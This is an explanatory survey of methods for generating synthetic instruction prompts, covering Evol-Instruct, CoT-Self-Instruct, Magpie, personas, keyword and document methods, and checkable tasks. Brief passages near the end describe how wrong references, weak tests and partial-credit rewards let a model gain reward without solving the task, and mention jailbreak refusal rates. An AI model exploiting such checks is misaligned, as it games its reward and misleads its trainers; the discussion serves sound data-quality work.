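A fourth round could add "Answer in 30 rhyming words, with a separate entry for every hour" to the houseplant question. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so no answer can meet both conditions. Either condition would be reasonable alone, but the generator is told to make the prompt harder in every round and is never told to remove anything. Four rounds can add 80 words to a nine-word question, and few people write prompts like that to a chatbot.

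The elimination step would probably miss this failure, because the new prompt differs from the old one and a model is likely to write a fluent attempt at the impossible task without the word "sorry". One of the examples Xu and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", is itself faulty because sound can't travel through a vacuum.

In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) evolved 200 GSM8K problems to look for faults in the rewrites. Some rewrites changed the problem's subject, added irrelevant details, contradicted the original conditions or called for unrealistic calculations. Elsewhere they found rewrites that were no harder than the original or had lost information needed for an answer.

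Some faulty prompts can be detected from the way a model answers them. An answer that contains "Please provide", or that begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, suggests that the prompt is missing something. These rules are easy to apply, but they find incomplete prompts rather than contradictory ones.

Auto Evol-Instruct has the generator list ways to make each prompt harder, plan which to use, rewrite the prompt and review the result. A second model reads a sample of rewrites, notes the problems and edits the generator's instructions. A program tries several edited versions of the instructions on held-out prompts and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate.

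With GPT-4 in both roles, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on the results:

| Training prompts | GSM8K, after 7,000 mathematics prompts | MT-Bench, after 10,000 chat prompts | AlpacaEval, after the same chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 6.88 | 84.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 63.2% | 6.80 | 86.7% |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 70.7% | 7.51 | 84.4% |

The gain in mathematics is large, and Auto Evol-Instruct roughly doubles it. The case for evolving real users' prompts is weaker for chat, where the two tests rank the methods differently. Too many edits can also lower accuracy. In an experiment on GSM8K, it fell quickly after 12 rounds, possibly because the instructions had themselves accumulated unnecessary requirements.

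### CoT-Self-Instruct

Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, also make the generator plan, but to write a new prompt rather than a harder version of an old one. CoT stands for chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its final output. For chat prompts, the method works like this:

1. A program picks a category and draws two seeds from it.
2. The generator lists what the seeds have in common, or the main elements of each if they share nothing.
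3. It plans a new prompt of a similar kind.
4. It writes the prompt.

The seeds share a category because the generator has to combine them. Given prompts for a complaint to a landlord and an apology to a customer, it might write a prompt for a letter about a late refund. If the seeds were about a bedtime story and a Python bug, it might write a prompt for a story in which a dragon repairs a loop, which hardly any user would ask for. Yu and colleagues had a model sort their chat seeds into eight categories to avoid such mixtures.

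For reasoning tasks, the generator reads two seed questions, writes a new one of comparable difficulty and solves it step by step. The final answer has to be easy to check, such as a whole number or a yes or no.

The comparison method, which Yu and colleagues also call Self-Instruct, shows the generator two seeds and asks for a new prompt directly. It is simpler than the 2022 procedure because it has no growing pool. In the reasoning experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 questions with each method, and these were used to train Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. The scores are for training on unfiltered questions, averaged over three mathematics tests and one science test with 16 attempts at each problem. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 36.1% before training.

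| How the generator writes the question | How it gets the reference answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | Directly, with the question | 42.7% |
| Directly | Step by step, afterwards | 49.5% |
| After reasoning | Step by step, with the question | 53.0% |
| After reasoning | Step by step, afterwards | 53.4% |

Better reference answers to directly written questions account for 6.8 of the 10.3 points between the first and third rows. The new way of writing questions accounts for only about 3.5, although this gain appears on all four tests. The last row suggests that solving the question while writing it adds nothing by itself, though the extra answer is useful later for filtering.

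The advantage of planning also depends on the number of questions and the model that supplies the reference answers. With 893 questions instead of 5,000, the scores were 49.1% for direct writing and 50.9% for CoT-Self-Instruct. When the weaker Qwen3-4B-Base supplied the reference answers, the scores were nearly equal, at about 42.2% and 42.5%. Better questions seem to help little if the reference answers are often wrong.

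For chat, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs per method. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model's scores determined which two became the pair. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Again without filtering, the average score was 47.4% for Self-Instruct and 53.9% for CoT-Self-Instruct, which adds planning. CoT-Self-Instruct scored higher in all four combinations of test and judge, by 2.6 to 10.2 points.

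Asking the generator for a chain of thought without giving it steps to follow did not help; the average was 46.6%, slightly below direct writing. Answer length may explain some of the gain from the full procedure, because the planned prompts were more complex and drew longer answers, which judges tend to favour. Yu and colleagues penalised length when choosing pairs, but that may not have removed the effect entirely.

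### Choosing the seeds

Even a small pool of seeds offers many combinations (893 seeds make 398,278 pairs), but it covers a limited range of tasks. Wang and colleagues drew six of the eight examples in every call from 175 seeds, so each seed must have appeared in at least 250 calls on average. They point out that showing GPT-3 coding tasks makes it more likely to write coding tasks. If a program draws seeds at random, the generated set will therefore reflect the seed pool's mix of categories. Drawing from one category at a time, as CoT-Self-Instruct does, lets the developer set the mix with quotas instead.

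Xu and colleagues found that replacing Alpaca's synthetic seeds with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online raised the average over nine tests from 59.0 to 61.9. But GSM8K accuracy fell from 37% to 31%, probably because about 12% of the Alpaca seeds involved mathematics, compared with only 4% of the shared conversations. Real users' conversations are a good source of seeds for general chat, but developers who want a model to do well at mathematics have to add mathematical seeds.

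The quality of the seed prompts may matter more than their number. Yu and colleagues started from two small, selective pools. One held 893 questions from a set of 1,000 that other researchers had picked out of 59,000, and the other held 4,000 real chat prompts filtered from 20,000. This seems sensible, since a flaw in a seed can spread to every prompt the generator models on it.

Developers can also use seed tasks to derive written principles for generating new examples. *Evolution without Large Models* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 seed tasks and a smaller model's imitations of them, and had it write general principles for better examples. The smaller model, Zephyr-7B, then followed these principles to generate 20,000 examples. Gemma-2B averaged 38.9% on six tests after training on them, against 37.0% after training on examples that Zephyr generated with Alpaca's method. A method that helps one target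 model may not help another. In the same experiments, Evol-Instruct data raised Gemma-2B from 35.9% to 40.1% but lowered Qwen-1.8B from 40.2% to 39.9%.

All three seed-based methods appear in Yang and colleagues' 2026 overview of current techniques, and newer work tries to reduce the seeds' influence on the new prompts. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes a prompt generator for a test of common sense. Like CoT-Self-Instruct, the generator draws its examples from one category. The instructions for each batch also name a tool or setting that earlier prompts have neglected and list recently accepted prompts to avoid. One filter rejects any prompt that repeats an earlier combination of tool, object and action. A similar filter for repeated combinations of task and subject could catch the verses about a pet fish that ROUGE-L lets through.

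Other critics think the methods need more than better seeds. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) objects that rewriting in the style of Evol-Instruct depends on loose verbal rules, and proposes combining specific skills and adjusting complexity separately. A fair test of such proposals changes only the prompts, so *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses the same training procedure for every prompt construction method it compares, including generic generation, targeting weaknesses and editing existing data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most methods generate the whole set before training starts, so what the target model learns or fails to learn has little influence on which prompts the generator writes.

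## Writing prompts from chat templates, personas and documents

A generator that imitates seed prompts tends to produce prompts similar to them. Developers can instead give it an unfinished chat, a description of a person, a few keywords or a document. These methods don't need an example prompt in every call, although the keyword and document methods below use existing prompts during preparation.

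### Magpie and the empty user turn

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. These fixed parts are the chat template. In Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's chat model from 2024, a user's turn is built like this:

1. a marker that opens a header
2. the word "user"
3. a marker that closes the header
4. the user's message
5. a marker that ends the turn
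6. another header of the same kind, containing the word "assistant"

Normally a person supplies the message and the model writes what follows the assistant header. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from WizardLM's) gave the model only the first three items. A language model continues any text it receives, so the model wrote a user's message and then the marker that ends the turn. *Magpie* then put that message into the full template, and the same model answered it.

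Write $T_{\text{pre}}$ for the items before the message and $T_{\text{post}}$ for those after it. The prompt $q$ and the answer $y$ then come from the same model:

$$q \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T_{\text{pre}}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid T_{\text{pre}}, q, T_{\text{post}})$$

The input in the first step never changes, so all the variety comes from random sampling, which is controlled by temperature and top-p. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common. Top-p removes the least likely tokens, so a value of 0.99 limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the probability.

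| Dataset and generator | Temperature | Top-p | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Air, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 | 1, 0.995 and 0.99 with each temperature | 300,000 per combination |
| | 1.25 | 1, 0.995 and 0.99 | 100,000 per combination |
| Magpie-Pro, Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.0 | 1 | 300,000 |
| | 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.995 | 300,000 per combination |
| | 1.25 | 0.99 | 100,000 |

This method produced 3 million prompts for Magpie-Air and 1 million for Magpie-Pro. Higher sampling settings made the prompts harder and much more varied, but slightly lower in quality. The model wrote the answers by always choosing the most probable token.

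Generating the prompts takes little compute. On four A100 GPUs, the 3 million Magpie-Air prompts took about an hour and a half, and their answers took 50 hours. Including answers, 1,000 examples cost $0.12 with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger one. The method needs a model with open weights because the developer has to control the raw text, and chat services normally add the template automatically.

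Xu and colleagues offer eight measures for filtering:

- the length of the prompt
- the length of the answer
- the task category
- a rating of the prompt's quality
- a rating of its difficulty
- its distance from the most similar other prompt
- a reward model's score for the answer
- how far that score exceeds the score of the base model's answer

Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied the categories and both ratings. The main filter for Magpie-Pro removed repeats, poorly rated prompts and answers with very low reward scores, then kept the 300,000 examples with the longest answers. Training on long answers helps a model in tests where the judge prefers them, so the AlpacaEval 2 figures below are corrected for length. All the models started from the Llama 3 8B base model, and Meta trained the last one.

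| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| Magpie-Air, unfiltered | 100,000 | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered, then DPO on Magpie pairs | 400,000 | 50.1% | 35.7% |
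| Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct | over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% |

The comparison with Self-Instruct is the fairest test of the prompts, because Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote both sets of 100,000. Magpie's AlpacaEval score is nearly three times Self-Instruct's. Xu and colleagues found that the Self-Instruct prompts mostly followed the patterns of their seeds. But Self-Instruct has its own procedure for writing answers, which may explain part of the difference.

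The choice of teacher matters more than the paper suggests. The paper concludes that Magpie depends little on which model writes the answers, but when Qwen2 7B Instruct answered the same 300,000 filtered Magpie-Air prompts, the AlpacaEval score fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, about the level of WildChat. Much of the headline result therefore seems to come from training a Llama base model on answers by Llama's own chat version.

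Magpie data was also less effective for training reasoning. The model trained on filtered Magpie-Pro solved 47.9% of GSM8K problems, while Meta's version solved 71.7%. The developers then added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described a mathematics assistant and the questions its users would ask. This led the generating model to write mathematics questions in the empty user turn. Adding 150,000 mathematics, coding and reasoning prompts made this way raised the score to 63.1%. A general system prompt, however, made the generated prompts easier and lower in quality.

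A late-2024 comparison by the Tülu 3 developers shows a similar imbalance. An 8-billion-parameter Magpie model scored 49% on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 39% on IFEval, where the Llama model scored 81%. Magpie prompts are good training data for ordinary chat, but few seem to contain exact format rules. LongMagpie, a later variant, places a long document before the empty user turn.

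### What Magpie shows about private training data

Magpie's success is a little surprising, since developers usually mask the prompts during instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that chat models still retain an implicit memory of the prompts they trained on. Pretraining may also contribute, since web text contains many questions that people have asked each other.

If the hypothesis is right, the prompts Magpie samples roughly reflect a training set that the developer never published. More than half of the Magpie-Pro prompts are requests for information. The next most common categories are creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. But a sampled prompt could be memorised, a blend of several memorised prompts or entirely new, and the output doesn't show which. The mix of prompts also depends on the sampling temperature.

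Some kinds of training prompt rarely appear in the Magpie data. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of it, though Meta probably used many harmful prompts to teach its model to refuse. The Magpie-trained model refused 80% of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around safety training), compared with 93% for Meta's model. The gap in mathematics may have a similar cause, although Meta also used far more data and further training stages. A developer who copies a chat model through its empty user turn will therefore probably lose some of its skills and safeguards.

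### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imaginary person, such as "a moving company driver". Putting a different one into each request gives the generator a different starting point, even if the rest of the request stays the same. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built a collection called Persona Hub this way:

1. A model reads a web page and describes someone likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A page of guidelines on injections for children yields a pediatric nurse.
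2. The model then describes people with a close relationship to that person, such as a patient or a colleague. Six rounds of this add people who seldom appear on the web, such as children and beggars.
3. A program removes descriptions that share nearly all their words with another. It then compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and removes any description with a similarity above 0.9 to another.

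This left 1,015,863,523 personas. To make a prompt, a program combines a persona with a task type and asks the generator for, say, a mathematics problem suited to that person. These are two of the personas that Ge and colleagues use to illustrate the method:

| Persona | Mathematics problem | Logic problem | Request to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving company driver | Will the truck need to refuel during three deliveries? | In what order should a couch, a bookshelf and a table go into the truck? | How do I get a grand piano down from the third floor? |
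| Musician interested in audio | What is the period of two combined sine waves? | Five speakers stand evenly spaced in a circle, with A opposite D. Which is opposite B? | How do the types of audio filter differ? |

The speaker problem is impossible because no two of five evenly spaced points lie directly opposite each other. A persona provides a setting for a problem but doesn't guarantee that the problem is logically consistent. Such faults may be rare in mathematics, where two experts found only 7 invalid problems in a sample of 200.

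The simplest way to write chatbot requests from a persona is to have the generator guess what that person might ask. A more elaborate version first infers a persona for each of a few real user prompts, then shows the generator these persona-prompt pairs as examples. Ge and colleagues report that this makes the results more like real requests, but it also requires seed prompts again.

Their training test covered only mathematics. GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million problems, each from a different persona, and GPT-4o solved them. After training on 1.07 million of these, Qwen2 7B scored 64.9% on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for the official Qwen2 7B Instruct. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the personas rather than the amount of data or GPT-4o's solutions, because they didn't train a comparison model on problems that GPT-4 wrote without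 personas.

Tülu 3 used GPT-4o and about 250,000 persona descriptions from Persona Hub to write roughly 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python problems and 30,000 prompts with exact format rules. These made up about 30% of the 939,000 prompts in the instruction-tuning mix. Each request for a format prompt contained a persona and one example of a rule, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. The developers wrote 33 examples by hand, covering the 25 kinds of rule in IFEval.

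When the developers removed the persona prompts and the IFEval score fell from 73 to 54, they also removed practice on the same kinds of rule that the test measures. This earlier result is therefore good evidence that practising those rules helps, but weak evidence that personas do.

### Whether personas add variety

Ge and colleagues checked variety by measuring the similarity between problems written for similar personas. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems had a similarity between 0.6 and 0.75. Problems were more alike when the request also fixed the topic, for example finance and probability. Problems with low similarity can still differ only superficially. In one example, the persona of a linguist interested in conversation led to a geometry problem about eight people at a round conference table. With a chef persona, the table would presumably be in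 a restaurant, and the geometry could stay the same.

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that persona-based prompts from Persona Hub and Tülu 3 were less diverse than human-written prompts from Dolly and No Robots on all five measures used. One measure was the compression ratio, which is higher for repetitive text because it can be compressed further. The ratio was 2.58 and 2.47 for the human sets, 2.84 for Persona Hub and 3.20 for Tülu 3.

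The comparison shows that personas don't make synthetic prompts as varied as human-written ones. It includes no synthetic prompts written without personas, so we can't tell from it whether personas increase variety. The Tülu 3 prompts are also bound to repeat phrases, because they all contain format rules from a short list.

In a second experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues had models answer 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, with a detailed persona, and with only the first few words of that persona ("a PR manager" without the interest in press releases for influencers). DeepSeek-V3's compression ratio was 2.36 with no persona, 2.27 with the detailed one and 2.30 with the shortened one. Asking for a shorter answer, with no persona, gave 2.29. Llama 3.3 70B gained even less from personas. Longer and more detailed prompts also tended to override the persona.

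This experiment measured answers, so it is only indirect evidence about writing prompts. Even so, it suggests that a job title may provide most of the benefit of a detailed biography. A developer who already samples topics and user types before each model call might gain little from a billion persona descriptions.

Personas can also introduce stereotypes. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten personas written by AI with ten written by human–computer interaction specialists who had little experience of writing personas. Participants found the AI personas clearer and more consistent, but also more positive and more stereotypical. The sample is small and the personas were meant for product design, but a prompt generator with the same tendency to stereotype would give every nurse persona a question about patients and none about tax.

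Newer methods try to make personas more realistic. *DeepPersona* (2025) criticises existing personas as shallow and generates much more detailed profiles. In a personality test, its simulated citizens of various countries came 17% closer to real survey data than ordinary simulated citizens. Greater realism may not improve training prompts, however, if the generator makes little use of the added detail. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from real social media posts to reduce demographic bias and contradictions, though these personas then reflect whoever posts on the site.

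*Persona Generators* (2026) aims to cover unusual users as well as typical ones. Covering the full range of opinion can produce hostile or antisocial personas, which are useful for testing a model's safeguards but risky elsewhere. The method generates short descriptions and then expands them, so a developer can filter the descriptions in between.

### Keywords

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained a model to write prompts from three keywords. Their method, SynPO, builds the training examples from existing prompts. A program takes two keywords from a prompt and adds a third from an unrelated prompt. If the original prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish, the three might be "poem", "goldfish" and "invoice". The model learns to reproduce the original prompt and its answer from these words, and so learns to leave out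 a word that doesn't fit.

Once trained, the generator needs no examples. A program draws three keywords from one paragraph of a web page, so that they are somewhat related, and uses a different paragraph for each new set. For example, "greenhouse", "humidity" and "tomato" could lead to a question about plant disease. In a sample of 1,000, SynPO's prompts were less similar to one another than those from Self-Instruct or two other large sets.

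The training of the generator used 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. In each of four rounds it then wrote 50,000 new prompts, and the developers built preference pairs from them:

1. The current target model answers the prompt.
2. A second model, trained to turn the target model's answers into ones like GPT-4 Turbo's, improves the answer. This becomes the chosen one.
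3. The original target model, from before the first round, supplies the rejected answer.
4. A small scoring model removes pairs in which the two answers score about the same.

After four rounds of preference training, Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 5.4% to 32.1%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.6% to 34.0%. However, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the small scoring model.

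These gains came mainly from the way the pairs were made. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, the developers took 20,000 prompts from each of three sources and ran one round of training. They made pairs either with SynPO's improvement step or by sampling five answers and taking the best and worst. The figures are AlpacaEval 2 scores, first with length correction and then without.

| Source of prompts | Improved answers | Best and worst of five |
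|---|---|---|
| SynPO keywords | 24.3% / 24.5% | 9.2% / 5.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7% / 21.4% | 9.1% / 4.6% |
| Collected prompts (UltraFeedback) | 23.8% / 25.6% | 7.8% / 6.2% |

Changing how the pairs were made moved the corrected score by about 15 points, while replacing collected prompts with SynPO's moved it by at most 1.4. The uncorrected scores were higher with the collected prompts. It is therefore safer to call the two sets of prompts about equally good than to call SynPO's more effective, as the paper does. SynPO's prompts are still useful because the generator can keep writing them after a developer has used up the collected ones.

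### Documents

Documents can supply the answer to a prompt as well as its subject. In instruction backtranslation, which researchers at Meta described in 2023, a model takes a passage from the web and writes an instruction that the passage would answer. The model first learns to do this from a small set of human-written examples. It then writes instructions for many passages, rates the resulting pairs and keeps the best for training. The name comes from machine translation, where developers make training pairs by translating sentences from the target language back into the source language.

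People wrote the answers, which may contain facts the model hasn't learned. But few web pages read like replies, and even a generated instruction that fits its page may be one that no user would type.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, a January 2026 paper, use real questions to get around this. The process has five steps:

1. The developers collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from forums, search engines, chat logs and existing datasets. They removed harmful ones and any that overlapped with common tests.
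2. A model replaced the specific parts of each query with labelled blanks. "What effects does diabetes have?" becomes "What effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" This gave about 18 million templates, each with a description of documents that could fill the blanks and answer the question.
3. A search system matched documents to templates by comparing embeddings. Among the good matches it sampled at random, so that the mix of simple and complex templates resembled that of real chats.
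4. Another model filled the blanks and assembled an answer, at least 80% of which had to come directly from the document.
5. A judge scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the developers kept those with at least 4.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote the first examples for steps 2 and 4, and small models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters learned to do the rest. The model writes only the beginning and end of an excerpt, and a program copies the text between them, which avoids generating long quotations word by word.

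One embedding for a whole document would mostly reflect its main subject. The matching model therefore also makes five local embeddings, each a weighted average of the embeddings of individual tokens. In a document of $T$ tokens, the weight of token $t$ in the $k$-th average is

$$w_{k,t} \propto \exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-kT/6}{0.05\,T}\right)^2\right], \qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

For a document of 1,200 tokens, the averages are centred on tokens 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and each gives nearly all its weight to tokens within 120 of its centre. A template can then match a single passage in the middle of a long page. The position of the matching average had a correlation of 0.99 with the position in the document that the answer came from.

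The process produced 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million different templates when applied to a corpus of about 300 billion tokens. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions. The number of different templates grows roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling the documents adds only about 18%.

The templates are worded realistically, but their mix differs from that of a chat service. About half of the collected queries came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but these produced at most 1% of the instructions. Half of the instructions came from GooAQ, a set of search-engine questions that made up about a seventh of the queries. The matching step favours questions that ordinary web pages can answer. A model classified 37% of the instructions as science, 0.6% as mathematics and 0.25% as code, and found that only 6% ask for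 a task rather than a fact. Even 0.6% is more than 6 million prompts, so a developer can still select by category afterwards.

The diabetes question also shows that an answer can be faithful to its document and still be poor. Its source was an online argument about flossing, so the answer covers gum disease and a dry mouth but omits the effects of diabetes on the eyes, kidneys and nerves. It also keeps the source's spelling mistakes. Patel and colleagues report that complex templates often fail because the system has trouble matching and filling them. One of their examples is a request for help with a medical note that is "healthcare-related", which hardly anyone would say.

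In the training comparisons, the developers used the instructions and answers in place of ordinary text for pretraining. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens from the same source documents. MixEval combines questions from many academic tests, and MT-Bench-101 scores answers to more open requests out of 10.

| Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate against it on AlpacaEval |
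|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's mix of rewriting tasks | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | |

The synthetic questions and answers are the closest comparison, because a model trained on plain documents has little practice answering questions. FineInstructions still leads by six points on MixEval. Its advantage is large on reading comprehension and MMLU, but it scores slightly lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall (20.9% against 23.0%). This suggests that the varied templates help a model use information more than they help it remember facts. The advantage on MixEval also held for models with 300 million and 7 billion parameters.

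These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for developers who want instruction-tuning data. Most of these developers start from a pretrained model, and the experiments don't test whether FineInstructions data improves such a model more than an equal number of Magpie or persona prompts would. The ratings below are therefore based on separate studies with different models and teachers.

| Starting point | Inputs needed | Control over category | Realism | Cost | Typical failure |
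|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template (Magpie) | An open-weight chat model | Weak by default, better with a system prompt | High for everyday chat | Very low, and nearly all of it for answers | Too few prompts for reasoning, exact formats and safety |
| Personas (Persona Hub) | Persona descriptions and a capable generator | Strong, because the request names the task | Mixed, and better with real examples | One generator call per prompt, often to a strong model | Stereotypes, or the same task in a new setting |
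| Keywords (SynPO) | Thousands of existing prompts with good answers, and web text | Weak, because the keywords set only the subject | Moderate, and dependent on the training prompts | Training a generator, then low | Topics that follow the web rather than users |
| Documents (FineInstructions) | Millions of real queries, a large set of documents and a matching system | Moderate, by selecting templates or documents | High in wording, lower in the mix of tasks | High to set up, then low per prompt | Awkwardly filled templates and partial answers |

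## Prompts for tasks with checkable answers

A task is checkable if a program can mark its answer right or wrong, either by running a test or by comparing the answer with a reference. A generator that writes such a task must also supply the test or reference answer. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers that pass the check, so the model also learns from any mistakes in the test or reference answer.

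### Mathematics problems with one right answer

A mathematics problem needs a correct reference answer and wording that rules out other correct answers. Suppose a problem is to find the acceleration of a ball thrown straight up, and the stored reference is −9.8. Correct responses could include 9.8 m/s² downwards, −9.81 m/s² and about −32 feet per second squared, but a program that compares numbers would reject all three. Adding "in m/s², to one decimal place, counting upwards as positive" to the problem leaves −9.8 as the only correct answer.

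The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a generator designed around this difficulty. It extracts question-and-answer pairs from source material, and all its later steps try to make the questions reliably gradable. When models fail a question, the pipeline separates four possible causes:

- **Wrong reference:** several attempts agree with one another but not with the reference.
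- **Ambiguous question:** a rejected answer is defensible under another reading.
- **Judge noise:** equivalent answers received different marks.
- **Genuine difficulty:** the question and the marking are sound, and the models simply can't solve it.

A failed question is worth keeping unchanged only if the cause is difficulty. Hard and broken questions both have low success rates, so a developer who doesn't separate them would collect broken questions while looking for hard ones.

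Competition problems dominate the open mathematics collections, so Beam's developers also generated questions from a synthetic university curriculum, much as GLAN did in 2024. For expert-level problems, they had models write a problem, try to solve it and refine it in a loop.

A generator can also write the mathematics before the story. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) translates seed problems into symbolic form, generates a new problem in that form and then turns it into words. For instance, the equation 5x + 6 = 81 could become a question about the price of each ticket when five tickets and a $6 booking fee total $81. An equation solver can supply the answer, $15, so the reference answer doesn't depend on a model's arithmetic. However, the answer can still be wrong for the story. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the answer 18.75, which works as a price but not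 as a number of children.

Formal proofs can be checked without reference answers. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes a simpler problem related to one the solver has not yet solved. The solver attempts the new problem several times, and the compiler for Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, checks each proof. This check doesn't show whether the statement was worth proving, so a generator can still produce trivial problems.

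A problem-writing model that is rewarded only when a solver fails can easily succeed by writing impossible problems or attaching wrong answers. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) therefore makes a verifier part of the reward.

### What a wrong reference answer rewards

Suppose a generator writes this problem: "A shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now?" The price rises to $100 and then falls to $75, but the generator stores $80 as the reference answer, as if the two changes cancelled out.

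The target model attempts the problem eight times, answering $75 six times and $80 twice. A common form of reinforcement learning gives each correct answer a reward of 1, then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

| Model's answer | Attempts | Signal per attempt if the reference is $75 | Signal per attempt if the reference is $80 |
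|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 6 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| $80 | 2 | −0.75 | +0.75 |

The wrong reference answer reverses the signal, so training now reinforces the reasoning that led to $80. The model may then apply the same false shortcut to other percentage problems.

If all eight attempts had given $75, every reward would equal the average of zero and the model would not change. A wrong reference therefore does harm when the target model sometimes makes the same mistake, which is more likely if the generator is the same model or a closely related one. Instruction tuning lacks this protection, because the model imitates a teacher's worked solution ending in $80 even if it could have reliably solved the problem itself.

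### Exact instructions

A prompt with exact instructions, such as a word limit or a required format, needs a program to check each constraint. Developers usually take an ordinary request, add one or more constraints from a list, and store the matching programs with their settings. For "Explain how vaccines work in exactly three sentences, without the word 'immune'", the developer stores a sentence counter set to three and a search for the forbidden word.

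Even simple checkers need careful definitions. A program that counts full stops will find four sentences in a three-sentence answer that mentions Dr. Jenner, so it will reject a correct answer, and training will then reward the model for avoiding abbreviations. If a prompt bans the word "immune", a search for those letters will reject the misspelling "immunedeficient" but accept "immunity", which the user may also have wanted to exclude. Developers can catch many such faults before training by writing a few answers that should pass and a few that should fail, then running every checker on them.

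Constraints also have to be compatible. A program can block pairs that always conflict, such as all capitals and all lower case, but some conflicts depend on the request. For example, a 30-word limit is impossible to meet when the request calls for an entry for each of 336 hours.

The developer must also choose how to combine the checks. If a model meets each of five constraints 80% of the time, independently, it meets all five in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of its answers. An all-or-nothing reward gives the other answers nothing, whether they miss one constraint or all five. A reward for the share of constraints met gives partial credit, but a model can get most of it without ever meeting the hardest constraint. Neither reward measures how good the explanation of vaccines is.

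A model can also learn a short list of constraints, such as the IFEval rules in the Tülu 3 prompts, instead of learning to follow instructions in general. IFBench, a 2025 test from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 58 other constraints. The release also includes 29 more for training, with programs that check whether a response meets them. Because the two lists are separate, researchers can measure whether training on some constraints helps a model follow others.

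### Coding problems and their tests

Tests for a coding problem have to accept every correct program and reject incorrect ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that returns the longest word in a sentence, and a test expects "tall" for "a tall tree". A correct function might return "tree", which is just as long. The developer can add a rule for ties to the prompt, or write a test that accepts any of the longest words. Tests can also be too weak. If the longest word always comes last in the test sentences, a function that always returns the last word will pass.

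Many tasks besides coding can also accept any valid answer. *ReSyn* (2026) replaces the reference answer with a checking program, because many reasoning problems have several valid solutions. A timetable puzzle, for example, might have dozens, and checking a proposed timetable against each rule is easier than listing every valid one. A model writes code that both generates instances of a problem and checks solutions to them. One program can then supply a virtually unlimited number of instances, often with adjustable difficulty, but a bug in the checker affects all of them.

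An early way to get varied coding problems was to start from real code. *Magicoder* (2023) introduced OSS-Instruct, which shows a teacher model a snippet of open-source code and asks for a problem inspired by it and a solution. The developers collected 80,000 snippets, each from a different file, with half in Python and 5,000 in each of eight other languages. A few lines that resize a photo might lead to a problem about fitting pictures into a grid. The snippets gave developers some control over the subject and kept the teacher from repeatedly writing the same textbook exercises. But the teacher produced only a problem and a solution, without tests for reinforcement learning.

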